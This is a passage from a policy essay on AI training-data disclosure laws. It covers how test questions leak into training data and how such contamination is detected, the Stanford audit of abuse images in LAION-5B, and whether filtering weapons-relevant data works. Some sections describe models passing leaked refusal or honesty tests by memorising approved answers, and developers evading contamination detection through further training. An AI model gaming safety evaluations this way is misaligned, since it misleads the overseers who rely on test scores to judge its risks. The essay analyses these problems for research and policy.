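The Lab also lists 46 models that it believes should have a summary but don't, including GPT-5.6 Sol, several Claude models and several of Google's Gemini Flash models. It calls this analysis preliminary. Some of the gaps may be lawful, since a provider doesn't necessarily owe a separate summary for a model derived from another, but outsiders can't easily tell which models are derived from which. For instance, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the Lab doesn't know whether Sol is based on Luna.

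OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how much difference the template can make. It gives separate size ranges for text, images, audio and video, names OpenAI's web crawler (the program that collects pages), and says that some of the data date from as late as 6 August 2026. It also names three OpenAI models that generated synthetic data for Astra. OpenAI's California document is short and includes none of these details.

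OpenAI gives less detail where the template calls for names. It identifies only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. In the field for the most relevant domain names, it describes kinds of site instead, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". It ticks the highest size range for all four types of data, which for text means more than 10 trillion tokens. It says its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, automated classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. That wording doesn't show which of these it used on Astra's data.

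These omissions are typical. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, and that most providers used Common Crawl without saying which version. Knowing the version could be very useful for safety because Common Crawl is public, so a researcher could search the same pages for test questions or instructions for making weapons. She still wouldn't know which pages the developer had filtered out. The Lab also found that the section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material.

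Smaller organisations, such as Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France, have most of the best grades on the Lab's list. The six large providers mostly receive a C or C+ for transparency and between a D+ and a C for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have a C and a D+. This is worrying for severe risks, because the most capable models are the most likely to be dangerous and their data are among the least well described. However, the usefulness grades mainly concern people's legal rights, so they only roughly indicate how useful a summary would be to a safety researcher.

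Voluntary transparency doesn't seem to fill the gap. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores developers on what they disclose, introduced ten indicators about training data. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* for the 2025 edition, Anthropic says its crawler obeys website owners' instructions and stays out of password-protected pages. That explains how the crawler behaves, but a researcher would also need to know which sites it visited. Shen and colleagues also point out that such an index makes companies comparable but doesn't make clear what each disclosure is supposed to achieve.

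### Why outsiders can't check the answers

If a developer wrote that its training data contained no medical records, prompting the model for some would not settle whether that was true. Getting none would prove little, because a model can memorise text without repeating it on request, and even deliberate attempts to extract training data recover only part of it. Getting one wouldn't quite prove the claim false, either. Shen and colleagues cite work by Ken Liu and others in which models completed passages word for word without having trained on them, apparently by stitching together fragments from elsewhere.

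Some of the required facts leave no trace in the model. For example, questioning a chatbot won't reveal whether its developer paid for a dataset or whether the people described in it consented. Shen and colleagues conclude that someone with access only to the model can't verify the general facts required by AB 2013, such as the approximate number of data points.

It's even harder to check whether a list of sources is complete. A researcher with a particular book in mind can look for signs that the model was trained on it, but she can't look for an omitted source until she thinks of it. When a developer says that its data "may include" something, no evidence could show the statement to be false. A vague summary is therefore safer for the developer than a precise one, whatever the data contain.

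In its California disclosure, OpenAI says it started collecting data in about 2018. In its European summary for Astra, it says its crawled data was collected from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although OpenAI has existed only since 2015. Both statements could be true if the earlier pages came from someone else's archive, but readers have no way to check whether that explains the difference, and neither law gives them a right to ask.

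Researchers at UCLA and USC sent personal-data requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and asked specifically about data used to train generative AI. None of the responses addressed that part of the request, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

Outsiders have often learned about specific sources through lawsuits and accidents. Johnston notes that litigation exposed Anthropic's downloading of pirated books. He adds that in 2024 the company hired someone to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, but he could find no specific mention of the pirated or scanned books in its AB 2013 document. Anthropic might reply that its general language about third-party data and intellectual property covers them. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly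 made by the data-labelling firm Surge AI, that listed sites workers should use or avoid while helping to improve Claude. The contractor had mistakenly left it in an open Google Drive folder, and the official disclosures did not name any websites.

Courts can grant more access to training data than either disclosure law does. Shen and colleagues mention *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which a federal court let data owners inspect OpenAI's training data. But this access is available only to people with a legal claim, and a biosecurity specialist who is merely worried about a model doesn't have one.

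Better technical checks may be possible. People who publish text can plant distinctive strings in it and later test whether a model has learned them. Developers could also use cryptography, publishing a digital fingerprint of a dataset before training and later proving that every step of training used only data matching it. This would prevent a developer from secretly adding another dataset and later denying it. But the fingerprint wouldn't reveal what the dataset contained, so an auditor would still have to inspect the data. Changing a few words in a document also changes its fingerprint, so the method is poor at finding near-copies. Shen and colleagues present these ideas as directions for research, and using the full cryptographic version for a large model today would require a great deal of extra computation.

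### Why vagueness pays

Weak enforcement matters more because developers mostly have reasons not to be precise. California's attorney general would probably enforce AB 2013 under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but AB 2013 doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each of the twelve topics counted once, a developer could owe at most $30,000. A court that counted each affected user would reach a far larger sum, so the penalty for a bad summary is still unknown and isn't necessarily trivial.

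Private lawsuits are unlikely to make up for this. Shen and colleagues explain that a novelist who sued under the Unfair Competition Law would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, not just because it trained on her novel. If she won, she could obtain restitution or a court order, but not civil penalties. She would usually do better to sue for copyright infringement.

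A full disclosure would help her do that. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally break the disclosure law, because the penalty for saying too little is smaller than the copyright or privacy liability it might incur by saying more. Johnston mentions a $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic faces over its training data, equal to the maximum penalty for 600,000 violations at $2,500 each. The settlement didn't result from a training-data summary, and it's hard to know how much a candid summary would add to any company's legal risk. But even a small chance of a claim on that scale would outweigh $30,000 in penalties.

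In December 2025, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel told a California legislative panel that developers shouldn't have to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

The dispute over copyright is bad for safety because copyright holders and safety researchers need much of the same information. A list of datasets that helps a novelist's lawyer find copied books would also help an evaluator find test questions in the training data or a child-protection group trace illegal images. Developers may withhold the list for fear of lawsuits, which also keeps it from the people doing safety work.

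Fear of copyright suits can't explain all of the silence, though, because a developer could describe how it filtered out instructions for making weapons without helping anyone sue. Trade secrecy probably explains some of it, since companies compete partly on how they choose and clean their data. Another reason is that neither law specifically requires information about safety filtering. A law that required developers to describe this filtering separately from their data sources might get more candid answers, because those answers would carry less risk of a copyright suit.

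The European grades fit the copyright explanation but don't prove it. Bria, which uses licensed data, and the Swiss AI Initiative have both published good summaries, and the assessors treated the Initiative's Apertus summary as a model for others. Both organisations may have less to fear from copyright holders than the large companies do. But an organisation that builds open models also has fewer trade secrets to protect, and may care more about transparency.

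European fines are at least large enough to influence whether providers comply. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models as the Act sets for violations of Article 50. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion a year could owe 3% of it, or €600 million. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, says that the AI Office is already investigating compliance with the summary requirement. If the Office accepts "region-specific portals" as a "sufficiently detailed" answer to a question about domain names, providers will have little reason to name the sites.

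## Can a training-data summary show whether a model has seen its test questions?

A training-data summary could help evaluators even if it named no websites, because they mainly need to know whether the data contained their test questions. At present, a summary can settle this only for tests that appeared after the developer stopped collecting data. For older tests, evaluators have to look for evidence in the model's output, which can show that some questions leaked but rarely that none did.

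### How leaked questions distort safety decisions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy that ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. Under this policy, OpenAI bases decisions about releases and safeguards partly on test results. OpenAI has warned that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Contamination can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A model that has memorised the answers to a test on growing a dangerous virus will look more capable than it is, and its developer may restrict it needlessly. Contamination can also hide a real danger. If last year's model had memorised the test and this year's model has learned the subject, both could get the same score, and the developer would see no change.

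Leaked tests of good behaviour are more worrying because they tend to make a model look safer than it is. A model trained on a refusal test's prompts and correct responses might refuse those prompts but still help with the same requests in different words. A model could also pass a leaked honesty test by repeating the approved answers.

The size of the distortion depends on how many questions leaked and how well the model does on them:

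score = c × (accuracy on leaked items) + (1 − c) × (accuracy on clean items)

Here c is the leaked share of the test. If 20% of the questions leaked and the model always answers those correctly, a score of 80% means a true accuracy of 75%, since 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%. In a refusal test the failures matter most, and leakage changes the failure rate by a larger proportion than the score. If half the prompts leaked and the model handles all of those correctly, a refusal rate of 95% means a true rate of 90%, so the model fails 10% of the time, twice the measured rate.

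An evaluator who knows exactly which questions leaked can drop them and score the rest. If she knows only c, she also needs the model's accuracy on the leaked questions to correct the score, because models don't always get those right. If she knows only that the data included some test material, she can't correct the score.

Even dropping the leaked questions may not be enough. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) took Olmo 3, a model whose training data anyone can inspect, and trained it further on half of the questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Training on reworded questions raised accuracy as much as training on exact copies. The model didn't improve on a related test, so it probably hadn't become much better at reasoning in general. That comparison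 is weak, however, because the model scored close to chance on the related test. If the same effect occurs in ordinary training, scores can be inflated even on questions that never leaked.

### What each detection method needs

The most direct way to find leaked questions is to search the training data for them, which requires having the data. The searcher splits each test question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 tokens, calculates what share of those runs appear in the data, and treats the question as leaked if the share is above some threshold.

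Two honest developers could report very different amounts of overlap for the same data if they used different thresholds for counting a text as unseen. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) counted a text as unseen only if fewer than 20% of its runs appeared in the data, whereas an earlier benchmark had set the limit at 80%.

Text search also finds irrelevant matches and misses some relevant ones. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, give the example of a stock phrase from American law school admission tests. Finding it suggests that the data contain questions of that kind, but not that they contain a particular question. A search for exact wording misses translations, summaries and paraphrases.

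Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much developers' standard filters miss. They converted test questions and training documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, picked the closest matches, and had a language model judge whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. They found such equivalents for about 76% of the problems in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP, two programming tests. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents.

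However, their definition of an equivalent is broad. One of their examples is a function that flattens a nested list, a standard programming exercise. A student who had practised it before an exam wouldn't be cheating, so not every such match necessarily makes a score misleading.

Canary strings are an easier precaution. The author of a test puts a unique marker in its files so that developers can discard any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the marker, the test has probably leaked, and anyone who can chat with the model can check. But the method works only if developers filter for the marker and people who copy the questions copy the marker too. A discussion of the test that quotes the marker but none of the questions could also cause a false alarm.

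An evaluator can test for memorisation without seeing the training data by writing new questions that match the old ones in subject and difficulty. A model that does much worse on the new questions has probably memorised some of the old ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had done very well on CodeForces problems and said there was no contamination. Zhang and colleagues recount that GPT-4 later solved all ten problems in a set from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

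Fresh tests are probably the best option for an outsider, but they have drawbacks. Continually writing new questions is expensive in a field like virology, where few people are qualified, and changing the questions makes it harder to compare models over time. The new questions may also be harder. And if Spiesberger and colleagues are right, a model that trained on the old questions may do better than it should on new ones in the same format, so a small drop in score doesn't prove that the old score was sound.

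Some test authors keep their questions secret instead, but everyone else then has to trust that the questions are good. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) mentions a benchmark of unsolved scientific questions, whose answers can't leak because nobody has them yet. This wouldn't work for most safety tests, since an evaluator needs to know what a correct or harmless answer looks like.

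### How reliable are the statistical tests?

Statistical membership tests don't need the training data either. They rely on a model's tendency to assign higher probabilities to text it trained on. The tester runs a question through the model, records the probability it assigns to each successive token, and compares the results with those for similar text that the model can't have seen. Most of these tests need token probabilities, which companies often don't reveal for closed models.

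Shi and colleagues tried 18 of these methods on OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, whose public training data let them check every answer. The best methods scored 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, such a method would correctly pick the training text about two times in three. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text, which is encouraging because many tests contain similar problems. But when the seen and unseen texts also differed in other ways, scores for the methods that need no labelled examples changed by as much as 0.42.

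A tester can get a stronger signal by combining evidence from many questions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) evaluated three such methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. One method that had worked well under controlled conditions wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 had trained on parts of two common tests, MMLU and DROP. That method needs comparison questions that closely resemble the suspect ones, and those available may have differed in difficulty or style. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection can't yet replace transparency about where data came from.

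These methods may do even worse on the most capable models, which are mostly reasoning models. Such models write out intermediate steps before answering, and usually learn to do so partly through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions from six maths and science tests, which raised its scores by 8.82 points on average. Several methods could detect this at first, but a short period of reinforcement learning on other questions made it harder to detect while preserving most of the gain. When the researchers instead used the test questions in the final stage of training for models that could already reason well, most methods did little better than guessing. The models were fairly small, so the results may not carry over exactly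 to the largest ones, but a developer who wanted to cheat could probably avoid detection.

A negative result is also hard to interpret. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out that a test may find no evidence of contamination because there is none or because the test is too weak to find it. They give an approximate formula for the smallest leaked share that a tester would have an 80% chance of detecting, if she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm:

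smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of questions she checks, and e measures how well the method separates seen from unseen questions. To be exact, e is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the unseen questions' scores. With 500 questions and an e of 0.5, the smallest detectable share is about 22%, so she could easily miss the 20% leak that turned 75% into 80% in the earlier example. To detect a leak half as large, she would need four times as many questions, and many safety tests don't have that many. Shihab and colleagues found the approximation unreliable when the required number of questions was small, so the result is only a rough guide.

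### How OpenAI found leaks in SWE-bench Verified

A tester can also try to make a model recite the test. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) cites Golchin and Surdeanu's observation that some models can recreate a benchmark's questions when given only its name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more systematic attempt. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers had widely used to measure progress in software engineering. OpenAI tracks this capability under its Preparedness Framework.

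Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The original fixes are public, so a developer that trains on open-source code can easily include the answers by accident.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them concerned Django, a framework for building websites. The hidden tests required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the problem statement didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1, a detail from the project's release notes.

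OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 had the official fix and could try different approaches over 15 turns. Another model judged how much each response revealed, and for the strongest examples OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its questions.

Claude reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini reproduced details of one problem and its fix when given only the problem's identifier. OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also rates it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

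The recitations are strong evidence of a leak, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a code comment word for word without having seen it. But OpenAI published examples rather than an estimate of the share of test questions that leaked, so readers can't use the audit to correct any model's score.

The benchmark also had defective tests and problem descriptions. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct fixes for lacking details that the description had left out. A model that remembered the original fix from its training data could supply those details, which gave it an extra advantage. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder leaks there with the same questioning. It later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken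 too.

OpenAI could do all of this without a disclosure law because the official fixes were public and it could query its competitors' models. A training-data summary that listed public code repositories would have suggested a risk of contamination, but people who build programming tests already know that developers train on public code.

### What the disclosure laws can add

Unless outsiders can query whether a specific text was in the training data, a summary can at best offer the developer's assurance that it removed test questions. Shen and colleagues suggest that the closest thing to a legal ban on overlap between training and test data is Article 10(3) of the EU AI Act, under which training data should be as free of errors as possible. A regulator could perhaps treat a leaked test question as an error, but the rule covers high-risk systems, such as those used in health care, rather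 than general-purpose models.

In a training-data summary, a developer can truthfully report having removed test questions even when many remain. Olmo 3's developers had used standard methods to remove them, but Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the questions from ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, word for word in one of the model's training datasets. If a model answered all of those correctly and scored 80% overall, it would have answered only about 60% of the other questions correctly. Outsiders could find the error because they could search the data, and the developers have since fixed it.

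A membership query would have detected the ZebraLogic leak too, because the copies were exact. It would be less useful for reworded questions unless the developer searched for similar meanings as well as matching words. It would also be awkward for an evaluator with a secret test, because she might have to show the developer her questions to find out whether they were in the training data.

The most useful entry in today's summaries is probably the date of the newest data, which for GPT-6 Astra is 6 August 2026. Tests written after that date can't be in the training data, and evaluators can compare the model's scores on questions from before and after it, much as people did with GPT-4.

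But a cut-off date can rule out only material published after it. A test released in September 2026 may still draw on old Wikipedia articles or exam papers. The date also can't show whether a model has seen tests published earlier, which include most of the established ones. And it's useful only if the developer gives it for all the training data, not just web pages, because test questions can enter in the final stages of training, as they did with Olmo 3.

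The entry on user data could help evaluators avoid leaking their tests. Zhang and colleagues note that a developer may store the questions people submit when they test a model and train later models on them. An evaluator who runs a private biosecurity test through an ordinary account could therefore leak it. If the developer discloses in its summary that it trains on users' conversations, she knows to opt out or get a written agreement before she starts.

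A list of training sources is more useful for suggesting that a model has seen a test than for ruling it out. If a developer names a dataset known to contain the test, an evaluator has good reason to distrust the score. If the developer names only Common Crawl, the evaluator learns almost nothing, because a test that has been on the open web for years could easily be in it. Even if the list doesn't mention the test's website, the model may have seen a copy of the questions on another site.

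### Would a duty to report overlap fill the gap?

One could reply that the laws are missing only one modest requirement. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that a developer who publishes results on a public test should also publish either its training data or statistics on the overlap between that data and the test. They compared this to statisticians reporting a confidence interval with an estimate. The developer would choose the method and would have to report only on tests whose results it chose to publish.

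They examined 30 developers' flagship models, using results released before September 2024, and found that only nine met this standard. Four had open training data, and five came with a published analysis of overlap or an account of how the developer had removed test questions beforehand. The five were OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra and Apple's models. Anthropic, xAI and Mistral had published no analysis, and Google had published one but hadn't explained its method well enough.

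Those counts are now two years old, and practice has changed at least a little. Anthropic published enough about its filtering for Claude Opus 4.5 that Spiesberger and colleagues could reproduce it, and their reproduction removed fewer than 1% of the reworded duplicates they had found. But readers can't tell from a description of a filter how many test questions got through, which an overlap statistic would show.

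There is a good case for a legal duty to report overlap. Developers that already search their data for test questions would have little extra work. They would also have less reason to be vague about overlap than about their sources, because a figure such as "4% of this test's questions appeared in our data" doesn't help a novelist sue or a competitor build a dataset. The figure might embarrass a developer that had advertised its score on the test, which is partly the purpose of requiring it.

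The main weakness of the proposal is that a developer can publish an analysis and still miss contamination, especially if it looks only for matching text. GPT-4 is one of the nine models that met the standard, but it is also Zhang and colleagues' leading example of a contamination claim that turned out to be wrong. Developers also use different methods and thresholds, so their figures aren't comparable. Zhang and colleagues tried to get developers to adopt a common procedure, and a few were interested, but most had too little incentive to take part.

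A law could supply that incentive by prescribing the method, which neither AB 2013 nor the European template does. It could require developers to report the score on questions with no match in the training data next to the full score, so that readers could see how much the matched questions affected the result. It could also cover the tests of dangerous capabilities and refusals that a developer cites when it releases a model, including tests that aren't public, which Zhang and colleagues' proposal would leave out.

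A regulator would still need access to the data to check the figures, but could do so by rerunning the search on a sample of the test questions. That is much easier than looking for sources missing from a list.

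## Can a summary reveal dangerous material in the training data?

Hazardous data is harder to look for than leaked test questions, which an evaluator already has and can search for. Someone looking for hazardous data may not know what to search for, and the law doesn't allow her to search for child sexual abuse material herself. The best-known discovery of such material depended on a dataset that anyone could inspect, and a summary alone probably wouldn't have led to it. Summaries could still help if developers had to report what they filtered out and how well the filter worked, but neither law requires that much.

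### How Stanford found abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a nonprofit that builds open datasets, made LAION-5B from Common Crawl. The dataset lists about 5.8 billion image links, each with a caption and some automatically generated tags, including the estimated probability that the image is pornographic. Developers use the links to download the images. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, were trained on parts of this dataset.

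David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory said in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), that his audit of LAION-5B began with a tip in about September 2023. Someone outside the Observatory told his team about problematic images in the dataset after failing to get anyone else to act. Fortune (2023) reports that this person had noticed suspicious keywords in the captions. The team sent a sample of links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. None matched, but the team then searched the dataset more systematically.

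Thiel started with the images that LAION's own tags rated most likely to be pornographic. PhotoDNA fetched each image from its link, so the researchers didn't have to download or look at it, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. In one segment of the dataset, PhotoDNA found 27 images, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION-5B also came with numerical representations of what the images showed, which Thiel used to find hundreds of thousands of new candidates with similar content to submit.

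PhotoDNA recognises only images that someone has already reported. To find new ones, the team used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, and sent the most likely results to the Canadian Centre. They also compared exact fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023) reported many hundreds of known abuse images in the dataset, along with new ones that outside organisations had verified. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* counts 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of them confirmed externally. Even the larger figure is less than one in a million of the dataset's images. The dataset probably once linked to more, because about 30% of the links Thiel checked were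 already dead. Models trained before those links died could have used the images behind them.

LAION withdrew the dataset immediately. It then compared its records with 16.2 million fingerprints of suspected abuse images and links, removed 2,236 matches, and released a cleaned version in August 2024 (LAION, 2024). LAION thinks its search refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links, whereas Thiel had guessed that the true number might be two to five times what he found. The search couldn't settle the number, because the fingerprints covered only material that child protection organisations already knew about, and an exact fingerprint no longer matches if someone has changed the image even slightly.

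Cleaning the dataset also did not change the models already trained on it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford considered the most popular for explicit imagery remained easily accessible until the company Runway ML took it down at about the time the dataset was re-released.

### Would a summary have been enough?

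A summary naming LAION-5B would have added little before the audit, because the dataset was public and people already knew that Stable Diffusion used it. The tip came from somebody who had read the captions. A summary would have been more useful after Thiel published his findings, when a regulator could have looked for every other model trained on LAION-5B and asked whether its developer had removed the images. LASST claimed this benefit for AB 2013, but it depends on developers naming their datasets. If a developer names only Common Crawl, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra, nobody can tell whether it followed the same links that LAION did.

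LAION had published much more than either law requires. The appendix to *LAION-5B*, the paper that introduced the dataset, answers 59 questions about how LAION made the dataset and how people should use it. LAION warned that the data included "sexually explicit, racist, abusive" content, advised against using it in finished products, and disclosed that it had removed certain images for safety. None of the answers mentions child abuse images, although 404 Media reports that LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility in public chats as early as 2021.

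When the story broke, LAION (2023) said that it had applied "rigorous filters". It had filtered the data, but Thiel thought some of its methods made little sense. For instance, LAION had used an automatic image analyser to look for concepts such as "underaged", a legal category that such a tool is poorly suited to recognising. He said LAION could have removed every *known* abuse image if it had worked with a child protection organisation. A summary saying that LAION had filtered out illegal content would therefore have been true, but it would have given readers false confidence.

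A summary would have been even less useful for a private dataset. Thiel needed the links, the tags and the numerical representations, and outsiders have none of these for a closed model's data. He suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees, and wanted outsiders to be able to audit their data too. He also noticed that the makers of newer versions of Stable Diffusion had become less open about training. LAION's openness exposed it to a scandal that a more secretive developer could have avoided, which gives developers a reason to disclose less.

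It is also possible to check for these images without full public access to the dataset. LAION cleaned its dataset by comparing fingerprints, without opening any of the suspected links. A company with a private dataset could do the same and publish the number of matches, or child protection organisations could run the comparison themselves. This is essentially a membership query for images, and it would protect children far better than a general description of the data.

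Even perfect matching against these lists would miss part of the danger. The Stanford study, as 404 Media quotes it, found that abuse images probably influence a model's output, but that a model can also combine what it has learned separately about children and about sexual activity. Thiel criticised the early developers of Stable Diffusion for training on pictures of children together with legal pornography. A developer could disclose that choice in one sentence, without giving anyone access to its data. The European template's question about illegal content wouldn't prompt that disclosure, because most of the images were legal.

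### Does removing weapons-relevant knowledge work?

No organisation keeps a list of fingerprints for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Most of this knowledge is legal and much of it is useful for medicine, so developers have to decide for themselves what to remove from their training data. There is little reason to make them disclose these decisions unless removal changes what a model can do. Several experiments suggest that it does, although removal alone doesn't make a model safe.

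In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which another AI model had compiled from biology papers. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the data in the main phase of training. A gentler version passed some of them to a classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

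The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but isn't itself dangerous. The test has a serious weakness: always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. To address this, the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They also showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

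The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. Resistance to this kind of retraining matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Safeguards added after training had failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the material from the beginning, whereas a model that has only learned to refuse still has the knowledge.

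But an attacker can also give the model a relevant paper to read. The filtered models could answer questions about biology when the text they were given contained the answer, and no defence the team tried worked against this combined with fine-tuning. The models were also small, and the test measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to help with laboratory work. O'Brien has written that filtering alone is "insufficient for open-weight safety" and that he worries companies are treating it as a robust solution.

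Filtering may also work only for removing knowledge. Two other groups removed toxic and other harmful text, and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, but needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. If so, a developer's statement that it removed "harmful content" could describe a useful safeguard or a counterproductive one, depending on the content.

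Anthropic found a smaller effect when it filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and the other on the same amount of unfiltered data. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

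(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Filtering didn't make the model significantly worse at general knowledge, writing or coding. But the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject, and the researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge that filtering removed. They describe an experiment and don't state which Claude models, if any, Anthropic trained this way.

Before filtering any training data, Chen and colleagues tested several kinds of classifier on artificial examples of harmful and harmless documents. The best one scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means it caught every harmful document and raised no false alarms. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The real documents may have been too different from the artificial ones. A developer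 that disclosed only the classifier's test score would therefore have made a useless filter look excellent.

### Exclusions in biological models

Some models train on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. This data is easier to filter, because viral sequences are usually labeled as viral. According to *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, from its training data.

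Such exclusions can work but still be cheap to undo. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), researchers removed every viral protein from a model's training data. The model became substantially worse at three tasks involving viral proteins, such as predicting the effects of mutations, and the loss grew with model size. Its performance on other proteins barely changed. But fine-tuning on the missing virus families recovered the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time. The researchers expect this cost to rise for larger models, perhaps enough to become an obstacle.

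The same researchers found that their models needed data from a particular family of viruses to model it well, and couldn't easily generalise from other families. This is encouraging because an attacker with the model and the computing power would still need the right data.

A developer could truthfully report that it had excluded all viruses from the training data, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing about them. *ViroBench* (2026) tests how well DNA models classify viruses and identify their hosts. Scores depended mainly on the models' training data, but AIDO.DNA-7B did well despite having trained on no viral sequences, though classifying a virus is much easier than designing one. The model may have learned from fragments of old viruses that animals and other hosts carry in their own genomes.

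Anthropic raises a broader version of this problem when discussing GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to capabilities with both beneficial and harmful uses. Some of these dual-use capabilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for GRAM or filtering to separate them cleanly.

Because fine-tuning on the right data is so cheap, some researchers would rather control the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels" according to how much it would help an AI model gain dangerous capabilities. Riskier levels would have tighter technical restrictions. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses a related *Science* article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026), and a proposal from the nonprofit NTI to restrict access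 to the AI tools themselves according to each tool's risk.

These controls would do more than disclosure to stop somebody from rebuilding a capability that a developer had removed. They could also slow vaccine research during an outbreak, when many scientists need the data quickly. The levels might be useful for disclosure too. If a developer stated the highest level of pathogen data it had used, a biosecurity specialist would learn something important without learning where to find the data. This would work better for biological models than for chatbots, because a chatbot's developer would have to assign levels to billions of web pages.

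### Would the required topics reveal any of this?

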